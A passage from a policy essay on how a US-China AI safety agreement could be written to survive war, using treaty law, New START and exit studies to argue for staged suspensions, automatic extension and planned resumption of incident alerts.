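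An agency would have one legal advantage over a two-party agreement. Caflisch's *Articles on the Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties* records that the International Law Commission's list of treaties likely to continue in wartime includes the founding texts of international organisations but not arms control treaties. An agency could also keep working for its other members if one left, and *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that many organisations can survive a single departure. That is less reassuring for AI, because the United States and China would be the two most important members, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, find that organisations are more likely to die when founding members leave.

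### Write the wartime rules in peacetime

A treaty's own clauses on war take priority over the general rules, so negotiators can settle in advance much of what would happen to the treaty in a war. They can also make some clauses separable, so that those clauses can continue without the rest. According to Caflisch, the International Law Commission's articles say that a state suspending a treaty because of war must normally suspend all of it. An exception applies if some clauses can operate alone, were not essential to the other side's consent, and can be separated without making the agreement unjust. An AI agreement could state that its incident alerts meet this test. New START had no such protection for its ban on interfering with satellites, which ended with the rest of the treaty.

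The Geneva Conventions of 1949 go further. A state may leave them, but a withdrawal announced during a war does not take effect until the war ends. Helfer's review of treaty exit in *Flexibility in International Agreements* notes this rule. The same rule would suit a promise to warn of a rogue AI, since that promise matters most during a war. It would not suit a limit on compute, because a government that feared defeat would be unlikely to honour the limit, and openly violating it could discredit the clauses the government might otherwise keep.

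An agreement with a fixed term also needs a rule in case it expires during a war. New START expired while the United States and Russia were hardly talking. An AI agreement could extend automatically until, for example, six months after the fighting ends.

A written rule can't force a government at war to comply, but it helps officials who want to keep a channel open, because they can point to an existing commitment instead of proposing a favour to the enemy.

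### Suspend in stages and prepare the return

Few security agreements provide for anything short of full performance. Helfer cites a study of 142 treaties that found exit clauses in 60 per cent of them, but in fewer than half of the security agreements. When an agreement has no such provisions, governments that want to suspend it temporarily improvise, as Russia did with New START and India with the Indus Waters Treaty. The other party can then treat the entire suspension as illegal, and no terms define which obligations should continue.

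An agreement could define the stages itself. This is one invented example for an AI agreement that includes inspections:

| Stage | What a government may stop | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Political dispute | Ministers' meetings, exchanges on model testing | Technical contacts, inspections, alerts |
| Armed crisis | Inspections of data centres | Alerts, sealed records sent to the neutral body |
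| War between the parties | Sending records, which stay sealed on site | Alerts, monthly test message |
| After a ceasefire | Nothing | Delivery of stored records, then inspections |

Making the first step easy may encourage governments to take it. Helfer argues that clauses that are too easy to use invite abuse, while clauses that are too strict lead to violations or prevent agreement altogether. *The Continent of International Law* argues that details such as notice periods keep these clauses from undermining cooperation. For AI, the most useful detail might be a time limit, so that a suspension lapses after 90 days unless the government publicly renews it.

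Evidence from human rights treaties suggests why the time limit matters. Many of these treaties let governments suspend some rights in an emergency. According to one study that Helfer reviews, governments answerable to strong courts and voters generally stated how long a suspension would last and which rights it covered. Governments without such checks generally did not name the rights and kept their suspensions in place for years. Courts probably wouldn't stop Washington or Beijing from prolonging a suspension of AI cooperation, so the agreement itself has to make that awkward.

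States that leave international organisations often return. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas collected 488 exits since 1914, including forced suspensions, and found that about half of the states that withdrew later came back. The United States has left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, and rejoined it twice, and is due to leave for a third time at the end of 2026. These figures come mostly from peacetime and from organisations with several members, which can continue after one leaves. UNESCO still existed when the United States decided to rejoin, whereas a two-party agreement ends when either party withdraws.

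Ease of revival is a strong reason to suspend a treaty rather than terminate it. Under the International Law Commission's articles, one state can ask for a suspended treaty to resume after a war, but reviving a terminated one takes a new agreement between the parties. Full exit may also damage a state's other treaty relations. Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, finds that after a state leaves a treaty, the other members ratify fewer agreements with it, including ones on unrelated subjects.

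An AI agreement needs a date and a first task for resuming cooperation after a war. After the Second World War, the peace treaty with Italy gave each Allied power six months to name the pre-war treaties it wanted to revive. An AI agreement could require technical experts to meet within 30 days of a ceasefire, in a country chosen in advance. Their first task would be to update the definitions of an incident and of a dangerous model, since both could be badly out of date after a year of war.

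### Narrow agreements may survive because they do little

Most of the low-profile agreements that survived require little that governments are reluctant to give. The Incidents at Sea Agreement did not limit the size of either fleet, and the launch notices do not restrict missile building. New START inspections constrained both sides more, and they stopped. A sceptic could conclude that any AI agreement strong enough to prevent a catastrophe would be too demanding to survive a war, and that the designs above would preserve only the parts that matter least.

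Narrow agreements have changed some behaviour. In 1983 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, told reporters that when the Americans complained at the annual reviews about a pattern of Soviet harassment, "those practices stopped". The Americans also changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers after Soviet officers objected, according to Winkler. Lehman had an interest in praising his navy's agreement, but he was also hawkish toward the Soviet Union. An AI channel through which each side could learn which of its tests alarmed the other would be worth having.

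The sceptic is still right about limits. The table has no example of a demanding, verified limit surviving a direct war between great powers, and clever clauses are unlikely to change that. But good design can keep the alerts going if a limit fails. Governments should therefore sign the narrow agreement on alerts separately and early, and not count it as progress towards a limit on frontier AI.

A narrow agreement could do harm if it made leaders feel safe enough to race. The remedy is to keep negotiating limits in peacetime, when they have the best chance of working, and to accept that a war would probably end them.

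### Insulation gives up a means of pressure

Governments value being able to threaten to end cooperation. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas estimate that states carry out only about a tenth of their threats to leave international organisations, because the threat is often a way to bargain. In 2018 President Trump threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs for the United States and withdrew the threat before the waiting period ended. Pressure can also serve a moral purpose, as it did when Western scientists cut contacts with Soviet colleagues over Andrei Sakharov's exile. A state that promises to keep cooperating whatever its rival does gives up some of its ability to apply such pressure.

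Beijing also objects because it wants crisis talks to cover the American policies that it believes cause the crises. From that position, separating an AI channel from the dispute over Taiwan would let Washington benefit from the channel while arming the island.

A threat to stop incident alerts is weaker than a threat to stop most other kinds of cooperation, because stopping them would leave both countries more exposed and neither could keep it up for long without hurting itself. Governments could still use trade, investment and high-level visits as pressure. An agreement could also deliberately include some parts that an angry government can cancel. In Moscow in 1980, for example, the Americans attended the naval review but refused the lavish social programme outside the capital, and Winkler reports that their hosts were offended.

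In his manual for the Quincy Institute, Michael Swaine responds to the Chinese objection by proposing a two-level dialogue, in which one group would discuss the policies that cause crises and another would discuss how to handle incidents. Beijing would get a place to raise Taiwan, and the incident group could concentrate on alerts. Swaine expects this to be difficult and slow to arrange, and people who sit in both groups could carry a quarrel from one to the other. But Beijing is more likely to agree to discuss the two subjects separately than to promise never to link them.
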